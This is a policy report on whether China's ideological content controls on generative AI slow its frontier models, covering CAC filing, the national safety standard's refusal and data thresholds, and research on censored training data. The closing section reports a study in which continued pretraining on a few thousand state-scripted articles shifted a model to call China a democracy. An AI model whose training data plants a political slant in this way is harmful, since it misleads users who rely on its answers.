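# Do China's ideological content controls slow its frontier AI?

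## What are China's content controls on AI, and what would it mean for them to slow it?

China regulates what public AI services may generate. A company that offers a chatbot, an image generator or a similar service to the public in mainland China must make it uphold the Communist Party's twelve "core socialist values" and prevent it from producing a long list of forbidden content, much of it political. These content controls, meaning the rules and the tests and filters that implement them, took shape in 2023. Many observers of Chinese technology expected them to hold Chinese AI back. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) compares that expectation with the record of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, whose models compete on the world market. Their success doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because the companies might have done even better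 without them, and there is no way to observe what would have happened.

### The regulator and its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is in charge of these controls and reviews public AI services. The government set up its predecessor in 2011 as an office inside the propaganda system to clean up the internet. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the CAC is now a merged party-state institution that the Party lists under its own Central Committee. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. The CAC policed content before later laws gave it powers over cybersecurity, data security and privacy.

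The core socialist values, a list the Party began promoting in 2012, include prosperity, democracy, freedom, the rule of law and patriotism. They are too broad to train a model on, and in practice the prohibitions that come with them are what bind developers.

Those prohibitions sit in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. China has no single comprehensive AI law, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes, and these were its first rules specifically for generative AI. The first duty in Article 4 is to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". The article forbids content that "incites subversion of state power" (as translated in Wang's 2026 *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*), endangers national security, damages the national image, or undermines national unity and social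 stability. It also forbids false or harmful information, a category the Chinese government interprets broadly, as Qi's late-2023 essay *AI in Chains* pointed out.

The Measures also cover training data. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, call the result censorship by design. The rules promote true, accurate and objective data, but the data must not produce a model that challenges the existing order or harms China's image. The legal scholar Ge Chen, whose work they draw on, concludes that developers in effect have to leave out whatever the Party considers politically sensitive. Chen infers this from the rules' broad wording, which does not show how much text companies actually discard to comply.

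Officials described their aims more mildly in their questions and answers on the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. They named false information, violations of personal data rights, data security and discrimination as the problems to solve, and gave development and security equal weight. They also confirmed that the Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

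The numbers come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation that took effect in November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. An appendix lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. Only eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, a category that includes subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The others include discrimination, trade secret violations, defamation and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields like medicine. In a note on the 2024 version, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished risks that regulators recognise internationally, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, from guidelines on China's political system and history, which are specific to a tightly censored internet. The Chinese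 word *anquan* in the standard's title means both "safety" and "security", which makes it easy to confuse limits that protect the Party's rule with limits that guard against mass harm, such as weapons misuse or loss of human control over AI.

### How developers build a chatbot, and where a rule can act

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean text and other material from across the internet. In pretraining, they run a model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They make small adjustments in response to the model's errors, changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Through this process, the model learns patterns of language and much general knowledge.

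Pretraining produces a base model, which is broad but unpolished. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons, answers and refuses. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples, and in reinforcement learning they reward some outputs and penalise others. Some of these rewards are based on human preferences. For mathematics and code, they can be based on automatic checks that the answer is correct. Finally, developers build the model into a service with a chat window, web access and filters that block certain inputs or outputs.

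The Chinese standard has clauses for each of these points. Before collecting data from a source, such as a web domain, supplier or open dataset, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. A second check after collection applies the same limit, and the provider must then filter all the remaining data. In a manual spot check of at least 4,000 items, 96 percent should pass.

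In post-training, providers must treat output safety as one of the main measures of the model's quality, and the standard suggests fine-tuning on specially labelled safety data. At least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously ask for banned content, and it must answer all others, so blanket refusal also formally breaks the rules. Once the service is running, keyword lists and classifiers screen what users type, and providers suspend service to people who keep entering forbidden material.

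A filter on the finished service may spoil an answer but leaves the model's weights unchanged, while filtered training data and post-training change the model itself. These effects also depend on companies complying. The translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation text say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter clauses are, given cutthroat competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

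### Capability, product and popularity

Frontier capability means what the most advanced models of the day can do in reasoning, coding, science and autonomous work. It is a property of the model, which is distinct from the consumer product a company builds around one or more models. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, and ChatGPT is a product. If a Chinese chatbot breaks off a conversation about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, its user has a worse product, but the underlying model may write code just as well as before.

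February 2026 was the first month in which Chinese models accounted for more than half of the world's token use, according to Wang (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). Wang attributes their appeal partly to low cost and partly to the most successful ones being open-weight, which means anyone may download and run them. A cheap model can win users without being the best, so the figure doesn't show whether the controls have left capability unharmed. One of Qi's worries is that restrictions and fear of penalties would drive users to foreign services and so deprive Chinese developers of revenue and feedback, but Chinese developers have not run short of users, at least worldwide.

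### What counts as a brake

In this report, a brake is anything that makes China's best models weaker or later than they would have been without it. This effect is easy to confuse with the capability gap, which is how long the best Chinese models lag behind the best American ones on a common measure.

Suppose an American laboratory reaches a certain score on a hard coding test in March and a Chinese laboratory reaches it in October. The gap is seven months. If the Chinese laboratory would have reached that score in August without content controls, the controls caused two months of delay and something else explains the other five. A chip shortage could produce a wide gap even if content controls caused no delay, and a country's own rules could slow it down even while it led the world.

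Late releases can also have causes other than content controls. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributed delays in releasing flagship Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, to new US limits on access to overseas data centres and to OpenAI and Anthropic blocking distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Both obstacles would slow a Chinese developer regardless of China's speech rules.

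An estimate of how much ideological controls slow Chinese AI should compare the current situation with one in which only those controls are removed. Without them, Chinese developers would presumably still filter out pornography, protect personal data and teach their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, since developers elsewhere do much of this too. Counting all compliance work as censorship would overstate how much censorship slows development.

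### Four routes to a slowdown

The controls could slow AI most visibly by delaying launches. A provider must complete a CAC procedure called filing, which includes tests of the model, before it opens a service to the public. The CAC has taken much longer than the rules stipulate in at least one other procedure. Its cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi lasted more than a year, DigiChina reported, when the stipulated period was 45 days, or up to three and a half months in contested cases. DiDi may have angered the regulator by listing its shares in New York after the CAC had asked it to wait, and the procedure was different, so the case is better evidence of the CAC's latitude than of the usual wait for a chatbot.

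Even a long wait delays only the product unless it also delays the next model, perhaps because the developer needs revenue or user feedback from the current one. If developers postponed their next training run while a finished model sat unreleased, that would be evidence of this effect. Training a successor or releasing the model abroad during the wait would count against it.

Compliance also takes staff and computing time. Providers must train and assess the annotators who label their data, have a reviewer approve every item of safety data, and employ people to monitor the running service. In September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the CAC announced that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training and output content. But the campaign behind the announcement targeted fabricated information,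 impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors, so much of this work might remain if the political rules were dropped.

Qi expected the burden of compliance to fall hardest on small companies, so if compliance takes up a lot of resources, small laboratories should fall behind large ones. Company records should also show researchers and chips moving from training to review. Small Chinese laboratories keeping up with large ones would be evidence against this, as would compliance costs staying flat while training budgets grow.

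Critics' earliest and most frequent argument is that content controls slow AI by making its training data worse. Qi argues that censorship during training narrows the range of text a model learns from, and that capable models need a wide range. The 5 percent rule could extend the loss beyond politics. If 60,000 of a web forum's million pages break the rules, the forum is at 6 percent and exceeds the limit. A provider that follows the standard then loses the 940,000 harmless pages too, including any that discuss chemistry or programming.

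Whether filtering hurts a model depends on how much equivalent text remains. The best evidence would come from comparing two models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered. Lower scores for the filtered model in mathematics, science and coding would support the claim that filtering slows frontier AI. If it did worse only on modern Chinese history, it would know less but would hardly be weaker in the capabilities that define the frontier. Filtering may also matter less than it did in 2023 because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, capability gains have increasingly come from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. Pretraining is still sensitive to data policies, however.

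That shift makes the remaining route, damage from censorship training, more important. A model uses the same weights for every task, so post-training that teaches it to dodge questions about Xinjiang could also make it more evasive or less accurate on unrelated ones. A loss of general ability from training a model to refuse or avoid certain content is called a safety tax. Wang cites tests in which Chinese models refused, evaded or repeated official framings on Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping. These results don't establish a safety tax, because a model could behave this way and still be excellent at mathematics.

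A drop in a model's reasoning or coding scores after political training would show that the training weakened it, as would a rise in those scores once someone trained the censorship out. Unchanged scores would be evidence against this. Outside researchers can run the second test themselves on open-weight models, provided their retraining doesn't teach the model anything else.

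## How does a model get approved, and how much time and work does it take?

Of the ways content controls might slow Chinese AI, approval delay has the clearest dates. It runs from when a company finishes a model to when the mainland public can use it. Under the Interim Measures, a company must complete a filing (*bei'an* in Chinese) before it launches a model to the public, but it needs no permission to train one.

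### Who has to file

Article 2 of the Measures covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts work that companies, universities and research institutes do not offer to that public, whatever the model's size or ability. A laboratory can therefore pretrain, post-train and test the most capable model in the country, and have its own engineers write code with it, without filing.

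Article 17 requires filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase from earlier internet rules. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the most detailed account of the procedure, reports that in practice this means nearly every public chatbot and image generator, whether people reach it through a chat window or an API, the interface that lets other software call a model. For that account, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024 who had guided AI companies through the procedure.

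Products for business customers face much lighter requirements, though the line between them and public-facing products is vague. Baidu's Ernie model has two entries in the CAC's older algorithm registry, one as a "service provider" for its consumer app and website and one as "technology support" for what Baidu sells to other companies. Industry insiders described cases to Bit Wise suggesting that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly enough to include some products meant only for businesses.

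The rules apply to services and have no separate category for open-weight models. The national technical standard defines a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service through an interactive or programmable interface. A company that only posts its weights for download runs no such interface, so under that definition it should not have to file. This is an inference from the definitions, and a regulator who reads "public-facing" broadly could disagree. Anyone who builds a public service in mainland China on the downloaded model still has to deal with the CAC.

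If a company's app simply calls another company's filed model through an API, the company registers the app with the local cyberspace office rather than the national one, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The app must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

### From registration to launch

The CAC set up its algorithm registry in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which choose what appears in a news or video feed. Providers had ten working days after launch to report the algorithm, so a product could be on the market before officials learned of it. Rules on synthetic media repeated the requirement in late 2022, and Article 17 of the 2023 Measures refers to the same registry.

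On paper, the requirements for chatbots stayed the same, but Bit Wise found that in practice the CAC had added a second, much harder procedure alongside the registry, with hardly any public sign of it. Lawyers came to call this a dual registration system, and it remains in place. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the firm Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), describes one filing with the central CAC for the algorithm and another with the provincial CAC for the generative AI service.

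A company typically starts by registering its algorithm. It reports its name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm and the result of a self-assessment. Lawyers regard this as largely a formality, and for many products the process stops there.

Public-facing products then go through what lawyers call the large-model filing. The company submits its safety self-assessment report, the user service agreement, the rules its data annotators followed, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. It also creates test accounts so that the provincial regulator can question the model before its public release. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies. Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward the documents to Beijing, and on whether a company applies or waits for the CAC to ask.

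Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu reported in the Financial Times in July 2024 that the CAC had made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI take part in testing of their models (quoted at length in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*). Officials asked the models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. At one company in Hangzhou, a CAC team carried out the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed and did not learn exactly why, so it asked other companies what might have gone wrong, adjusted its model and tried again. "We passed the second time but the whole process took months," an employee said. According to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarises the same report, officials also examine training data and safety procedures.

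Resubmission is the part of the procedure most likely to take up engineers' time. If a model does not pass, the company fine-tunes it and submits it again, for as many rounds as the CAC wants. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and retry, but some companies may repeat this for a long time. A company that does not know which answers kept its model from passing has to guess what to change, and may change more than it needs to.

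The CAC seems to keep talking with providers after a model launches, much as it does with social media platforms. The national standard calls for providers to repeat the safety assessment in-house when they make an important update. It doesn't define "important" or require providers to wait for officials to test the model again.

### What the technical standard asks for

The documents in a filing follow a technical standard that has two main versions. TC260, a national standards committee, issued the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. The second is a national standard, which the committee released as a draft for comment in May 2024, adopted in April 2025 and brought into force on 1 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. It outranks TC260-003 but is recommended rather than legally binding. Bit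 Wise said it might become binding in practice in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the 2024 draft.

The 31 risks and nearly all the numbers carried over unchanged. The status of the numbers did not. TC260-003 set out the question banks and pass marks in its main chapters. The State Administration for Market Regulation text moves most of them to an appendix of assessment methods marked "for reference", and keeps in its main body the 5 percent limit on bad content in a data source and the 90 percent pass mark for outputs. These are the tests, each of which the provider runs itself:

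| What the provider checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 random items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by keyword or classifier | 10% of all data of each type | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Keyword list | 10,000 terms, updated weekly | none |
| Answers to general test questions | Bank of 2,000, updated monthly; 1,000 drawn for a check by hand and 1,000 for an automatic one | 90% free of the listed risks |
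| Questions the model must refuse | Bank of 500, updated monthly; 300 drawn | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | Bank of 500, updated monthly; 300 drawn | At most 5% refused |

The standard sets two refusal thresholds, and meeting one makes it harder to meet the other. A model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions on forbidden topics, but it may refuse no more than 15 of 300 questions it is supposed to answer. Accounts often mention only one threshold. McMorrow and Hu wrote that models should not reject more than 5 percent of the questions put to them, but in the standard that cap applies only to questions a model is supposed to answer.

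The must-answer bank has to include at least 20 questions each on China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and national heroes, as well as on gender, age, occupation and health. If the bank holds 500 questions, with 20 on the political system and 20 on history, a model trained to refuse everything on those two topics refuses 8 percent of the bank and can expect to fail. The developer therefore has to teach the model to tell acceptable questions about Chinese history from forbidden ones, which takes more work than blocking the subject.

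Politics gets extra weight in these tests, but less than press accounts suggest. The keyword list needs at least 200 terms for each of the eight risks under core socialist values and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. It has no minimum for commercial violations or violations of individual rights. These minimums account for 2,500 of the 10,000 terms, and the developer chooses the rest. Woo (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *China is worried AI threatens party rule* that chatbots must pass an ideological test before public release, and a summary of the article puts the test at 2,000 questions. That figure matches the minimum size of the standard's general question bank. Only 400 of those questions have to concern core socialist values, a category that also covers terrorism and pornography. The officials' own test may be more political, since everyone Bit Wise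 spoke to agreed that content control was central to it.

Some of the changes between the two versions bear on how freely developers can work:

- TC260-003 required anyone who built a service on another company's foundation model to use one that had been filed. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, while some lawyers thought that enough fine-tuning would solve the problem. The national standard has no such clause, which also removes one reason for the developer of an open-weight model to file it.
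- TC260-003 barred training on information that Chinese law requires to be blocked. The national standard drops that sentence, though the duty to filter all training data remains.
- The 2024 text told providers to assess the supply chain of their chips and to watch for long-term dangers such as self-replicating AI. Neither passage survives.
- The national standard adds checks for hidden backdoors, test questions in every language the service supports, and rules for models that run on a phone or laptop. Such a device must carry its own keyword filter and update it whenever it goes online.

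### How much work this is

The sampling itself takes little work. For a text-only model, a reviewer would judge 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 possible refusals by hand. At a minute each, that would take one person about 93 hours, or a little over two weeks. The automatic check of a tenth of the training data uses computing time, but the provider has to run filters over all of the data anyway.

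Building and maintaining the material takes longer. Somebody has to write the questions, replace some of them every month, update the keywords every week and label examples for safety training. One draft of a companion standard on annotation would have required at least 30 percent of a developer's labels to be for safety. A developer with 70,000 labels for improving its model's abilities would have needed at least another 30,000 for safety.

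Provincial regulators also often want more than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of the required 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent instead of the required 95. NetEase has a commercial reason to recommend thoroughness, but its advice fits the Financial Times account of a company that failed an audit without a clear explanation.

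Companies can also do less than the full requirements. TC260-003 let a provider report that it did not yet meet a requirement if it described what it had tried and how it planned to comply. Developers may hand the tests to an outside assessor, but industry insiders say practically none do, so regulators mostly see companies' own test results. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies may train on non-compliant data and conceal it. Several lawyers likewise said that the rules on tracing data sources and respecting intellectual property are hard to enforce. Companies have more difficulty hiding problems in a model's answers, because officials can question the model themselves.

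Because some uncertainty remains about what officials want, specialised agencies now help technology companies through the tests. McMorrow and Hu spoke to staff at such groups, and Woo reported that the rules had given rise to them. Their existence is evidence that passing is hard enough for companies to pay for help. The agencies also spread knowledge of what officials want, so a small laboratory doesn't have to work it all out for itself.

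No public source gives a company's total spending on the approval procedure. Most of the tasks require annotators, lawyers and testers. The people who design and train frontier models are scarcer, and they are needed mainly when a model has to be retuned.

### Registration or licence?

Two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy describe the procedure in nearly opposite terms. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices instead of obtaining a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators treated the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The difference matters greatly to a developer because a licence lets the regulator decide the launch date, while registration requires some paperwork.

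The wording of the law supports Zhang. The Measures refer only to filing, they use an existing registry that allowed companies to report after launch, and no official document announces a licence for generative AI. But for public chatbots, the evidence from practice supports Sheehan. Officials get access to models before launch, send them back for more tuning, and can keep a service offline until they are satisfied. The Hangzhou company could not have launched first and reported within ten days.

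Zhang's description fits other products better. Many need only the algorithm registration, and apps that call a filed model register with a local office. The CAC has said since 2024 that it wants to simplify filing and cut its cost. China now requires something close to a licence for the model behind a public service, and lighter registration for much of what companies build on top of it.

### How long approval takes

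The CAC does not publish waiting times. It announces which services have completed a filing, but not when they applied or which others are still trying. The available evidence is a handful of cases and a running total of completed filings.

The best-known early case is Baidu's Ernie Bot. Baidu presented it on 16 March 2023 and gave access to invited testers, then opened it to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months later. For much of that time there was no procedure to complete, because the Measures took effect only on 15 August. Baidu also kept developing its models during the wait, announcing an improved one, Ernie 3.5, in June, while most of the public still had no access.

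The Financial Times account from 2024, which gives the time only as "months", comes from one employee of one company that had to take the test twice. Victor Mair, who quoted it on Language Log, thought that testing on this basis would make China's AI efforts end in "abject failure". Seventeen months later, with the test still in place, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese models were scoring well in international rankings, including in coding, according to the extract in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*.

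The number of filed services is easier to trace. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counted 64 at the end of 2023, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) give later totals. The latest is 1,245, from the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*.

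| End of | Services filed, in total | New filings per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 46 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 67 |

Another 955 apps and functions had registered locally by the end of October 2026. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications. The CAC now completes more than three times as many filings a month as it did then, so a shortage of examiners has not put a fixed limit on the number of services.

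Applicants can wait a long time even when officials complete many applications each month. In a steady queue, the average wait is the number of pending applications divided by the number completed each month. At 67 a month, the average wait would be one month with 67 applications pending and about six months with 400, but the number pending is not public. The totals also combine frontier chatbots with minor services.

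Earlier data have a similar weakness. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45 percent had completed a filing. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to open them to the public, so the other 55 percent can't all be assumed to have been waiting or rejected.

Apple has had the longest of the well-known waits. Regulators accepted its filing in July 2026, when Apple was reported to be working with Baidu and Alibaba on the service (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). In October, nearly two years after its launch elsewhere, Apple Intelligence was still unavailable in mainland China (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). On its face this looks like a two-year approval delay.

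About five months of the wait for Apple Intelligence on phones in China came after the regulator had approved it. Apple completed its filing for phones on 8 July 2026, according to China.org.cn's *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026), in which the analyst Liu Dingding warned that this did not mean an immediate launch. TechNode's *Apple confirms Qwen integration for China AI rollout* (2026) reported that a test version followed on 4 November, with Alibaba's Qwen built into Siri and Apple's writing and image tools. Apple completed a further filing for tablets and laptops by 9 November and planned the full release for December, according to iFeng's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026).

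The wait before July had several possible causes. Apple needed a Chinese partner, and Reuters reported in August that it had trained a model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. The date of Apple's application is not public. Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) carried the CAC's notice, which listed Apple's filing among seven for AI that runs on phones. The others included filings from Huawei, OPPO, Xiaomi and Samsung, so Apple may have waited partly for the CAC to start clearing this kind of product. The delay kept a product from iPhone owners, but Alibaba could continue training Qwen throughout.

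### What a filing moves and what it leaves alone

A hypothetical laboratory in Hangzhou finishes its first flagship model today, 5 December 2026, and has no filed service yet. This example assumes that filing takes four months, which is a guess at what "months" means. The laboratory submits its documents immediately and gives the provincial office test accounts. Officials send the model back in late December, engineers spend three weeks tuning it, and the filing is approved on 5 April 2027 after a second round of tests. The laboratory opens its chatbot to the mainland public that day instead of in December.

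The laboratory's engineers can use the model on 5 December, without waiting for approval, to write code or produce training data for its successor, because Article 2 exempts internal use. If the next pretraining run is due to start on 10 January, the filing gives no legal reason to postpone it. The company can also offer the model to customers abroad before Christmas, since the Measures cover only services to the mainland public. Bit Wise expected some companies to do this while they waited for approval. If the above reading of the rules on open weights is right, the company can also publish the weights in December.

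This model launched in China in April, but its overseas version was already available in December, which is the better date for judging China's progress in AI capability.

The filing delays the successor only if it deprives the successor of something it needs, such as staff or money. If the three weeks of tuning occupy the ten engineers who were to prepare the January run, and nobody can replace them, the run starts up to three weeks late, not four months. The delay could be longer if the company was counting on Chinese subscriptions to pay for the run, which is a greater risk for a start-up than for Alibaba or ByteDance.

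Even the April date may not apply to a laboratory whose chatbot is already on the Cyberspace Administration of China's list. The laboratory would be updating a filed service, and the standard calls for it to repeat its assessment in-house. In September and October 2026, the agency recorded 133 new filings and a change to one existing filing. Chinese companies release new versions far more often than that, so either most updates go live without reopening the filing or companies file some new versions as new services. If the first explanation is the main one, the full wait falls mostly on newcomers and seldom on the established laboratories that build most of China's leading models.

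## Does training on censored data make a model less capable?

Censored training data could weaken a model itself, whereas filing can hold back a product without changing the model behind it. Critics have long predicted that censorship would deprive Chinese models of the text they need.

### The starvation argument

In a 2023 South China Morning Post article, *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*, Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, called information the raw fuel of large language models and predicted that censorship would leave China with small ones. Roach conceded that nobody could measure the effect precisely, but used Freedom House's 2022 survey of internet freedom as a rough guide. The survey gave China 2 points out of 35 for freedom from limits on online content, against an average of 20. Roach also pointed to the disappointing first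 versions of Baidu's Ernie Bot and its Chinese rivals.

The argument combines three kinds of censorship. The first shapes the Chinese web before any developer collects text from it. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) describes how censors delete posts and ban accounts, citizens censor themselves, and bots and paid commenters fill online discussions with official talking points. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so a developer can't get most of its Chinese text elsewhere. The second is the Great Firewall, which blocks mainland users from foreign sites such as Wikipedia. The third and newest is the requirement in the 2023 Interim Measures that training data come from "lawful sources". *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (Global Voices, 2025) interprets this as excluding anything the authorities censor or consider illegal.

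Only the rule on lawful sources is a content control on AI. If Beijing repealed its AI rules, developers would still face a censored Chinese web and a blocked Wikipedia. The censored web also handicaps American developers who want their models to speak Chinese, since they collect many of the same pages. Roach cited a test in which ChatGPT-3.5, an American model, produced far more false information in Chinese than in English.

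Chinese researchers Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025) write in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* that a shortage of high-quality Chinese datasets often limits the performance of Chinese models. They treat this as a problem of quality, and they responded by building better datasets for pretraining and post-training, which developers can do without any change in the political rules.

A newer version of the argument relies on model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train on text written by earlier models. *Inside China, artificial intelligence is a snake eating its own tail* (2026), an opinion piece on the defence news site C4ISRNET, argues that Chinese models refuse questions about Tiananmen or repeat official language, and that the next generation then trains on text with those gaps. Its main warning is that China's leaders will rely on the resulting models for decisions about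 economics, geopolitics and public health. This loop could well make Chinese models worse at politics with each generation, but it is harder to see how it would make them worse at algebra.

### Two encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared what software learns from Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, with what it learns from the uncensored Chinese-language Wikipedia. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and accepts only state media as sources on sensitive subjects. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the June Fourth movement of 1989, the site returned an error. China has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia completely since 2015. Wikipedia lost readers and contributors because of the block, and by 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries.

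The experiment predates today's chatbots and used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case). Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Another team had already made embeddings from each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. Yang and Roberts took groups of political words and measured how much closer each word was to terms for stability and prosperity than to terms for chaos and decline.

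The Baidu Baike embeddings placed words for democracy, freedom and collective action closer to chaos than the Wikipedia embeddings did, by 0.50 to 0.66 standard deviations. They also placed words for the Communist Party closer to stability, by 1.05 standard deviations. A difference of 0.5 conventionally counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

Yang and Roberts then checked whether this affected a practical task. They trained three kinds of classifier to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same hand-labelled examples each time and changing only the embeddings. They tested the classifiers on headlines that contained politically charged words:

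| Classifier | Accuracy with Baidu Baike | Accuracy with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 76.83% | 76.29% |
| Support vector machine | 77.12% | 76.68% |
| TextCNN (a small neural network) | 82.84% | 81.60% |

The classifiers trained on Baidu Baike, the censored encyclopedia, did slightly better each time than those trained on Wikipedia, on the subjects where censorship should do the most harm. The two sets made different mistakes. One Baidu Baike classifier marked as negative a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does, which human readers had labelled positive. Its Wikipedia counterpart marked a headline about cancel culture in the West as positive, and human readers disagreed.

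These results show a political slant with no loss of overall accuracy, but they don't prove that censorship is harmless. Baidu Baike's much greater size may have made up for what its censors removed, and Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate censorship from other differences between the sites. They also found signs of missing knowledge. Of 18 people whom the Party denounces, two-thirds had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia was much smaller.

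### The authoritarian data problem

Eddie Yang's later work did find a loss of performance, but in AI used for censorship. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that people living under repression hide what they think, so their writing contains less of the information that a censor's AI needs to learn from. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports an experiment with data on Chinese censorship, in which the AI censored less accurately the more censorship and repression there had already been. The drop was larger in times of crisis, when people reveal their real preferences. More data did not easily solve the problem, though the existence of freer countries could help the censors. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same weakness as an inherent limit of the AI censorship tools on platforms such as WeChat and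 Weibo.

*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) argues that censorship and propaganda in autocracies affect models built in democracies, while data from democracies helps autocracies build AI for repression. This is different from claiming that autocracies will build worse AI in general, as the name "authoritarian data problem" might suggest. According to the summary on the Journal of Democracy's *Margaret E. Roberts* page, autocracies even have the advantage, because they collect valuable data from democracies, which take in tainted data in return.

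Yang's finding probably extends to other tasks that depend on what Chinese citizens honestly think, such as forecasting unrest. It has little bearing on software, since programmers have no political reason to hide how their code works.

### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced official Chinese text into training datasets. They gathered about 530,000 government-scripted newspaper articles and another 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then looked for long passages that these articles shared with CulturaX, an open dataset drawn from web crawls.

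Of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, 3.1 million (1.64 percent) overlapped substantially with the official text, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. This overlap was concentrated in documents about politics. The share reached 24 percent for some keywords related to political leaders and institutions, but stayed near the overall rate for football and the weather.

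To test how such text affects a model, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media about similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. They saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave all the copies the same training in following English instructions. They then asked the copies 144 questions in Chinese about China and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

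After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. The original model answered that China is an autocracy. After retraining on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country and not an autocracy. A version retrained on 64,000 ordinary web pages still gave the original answer.

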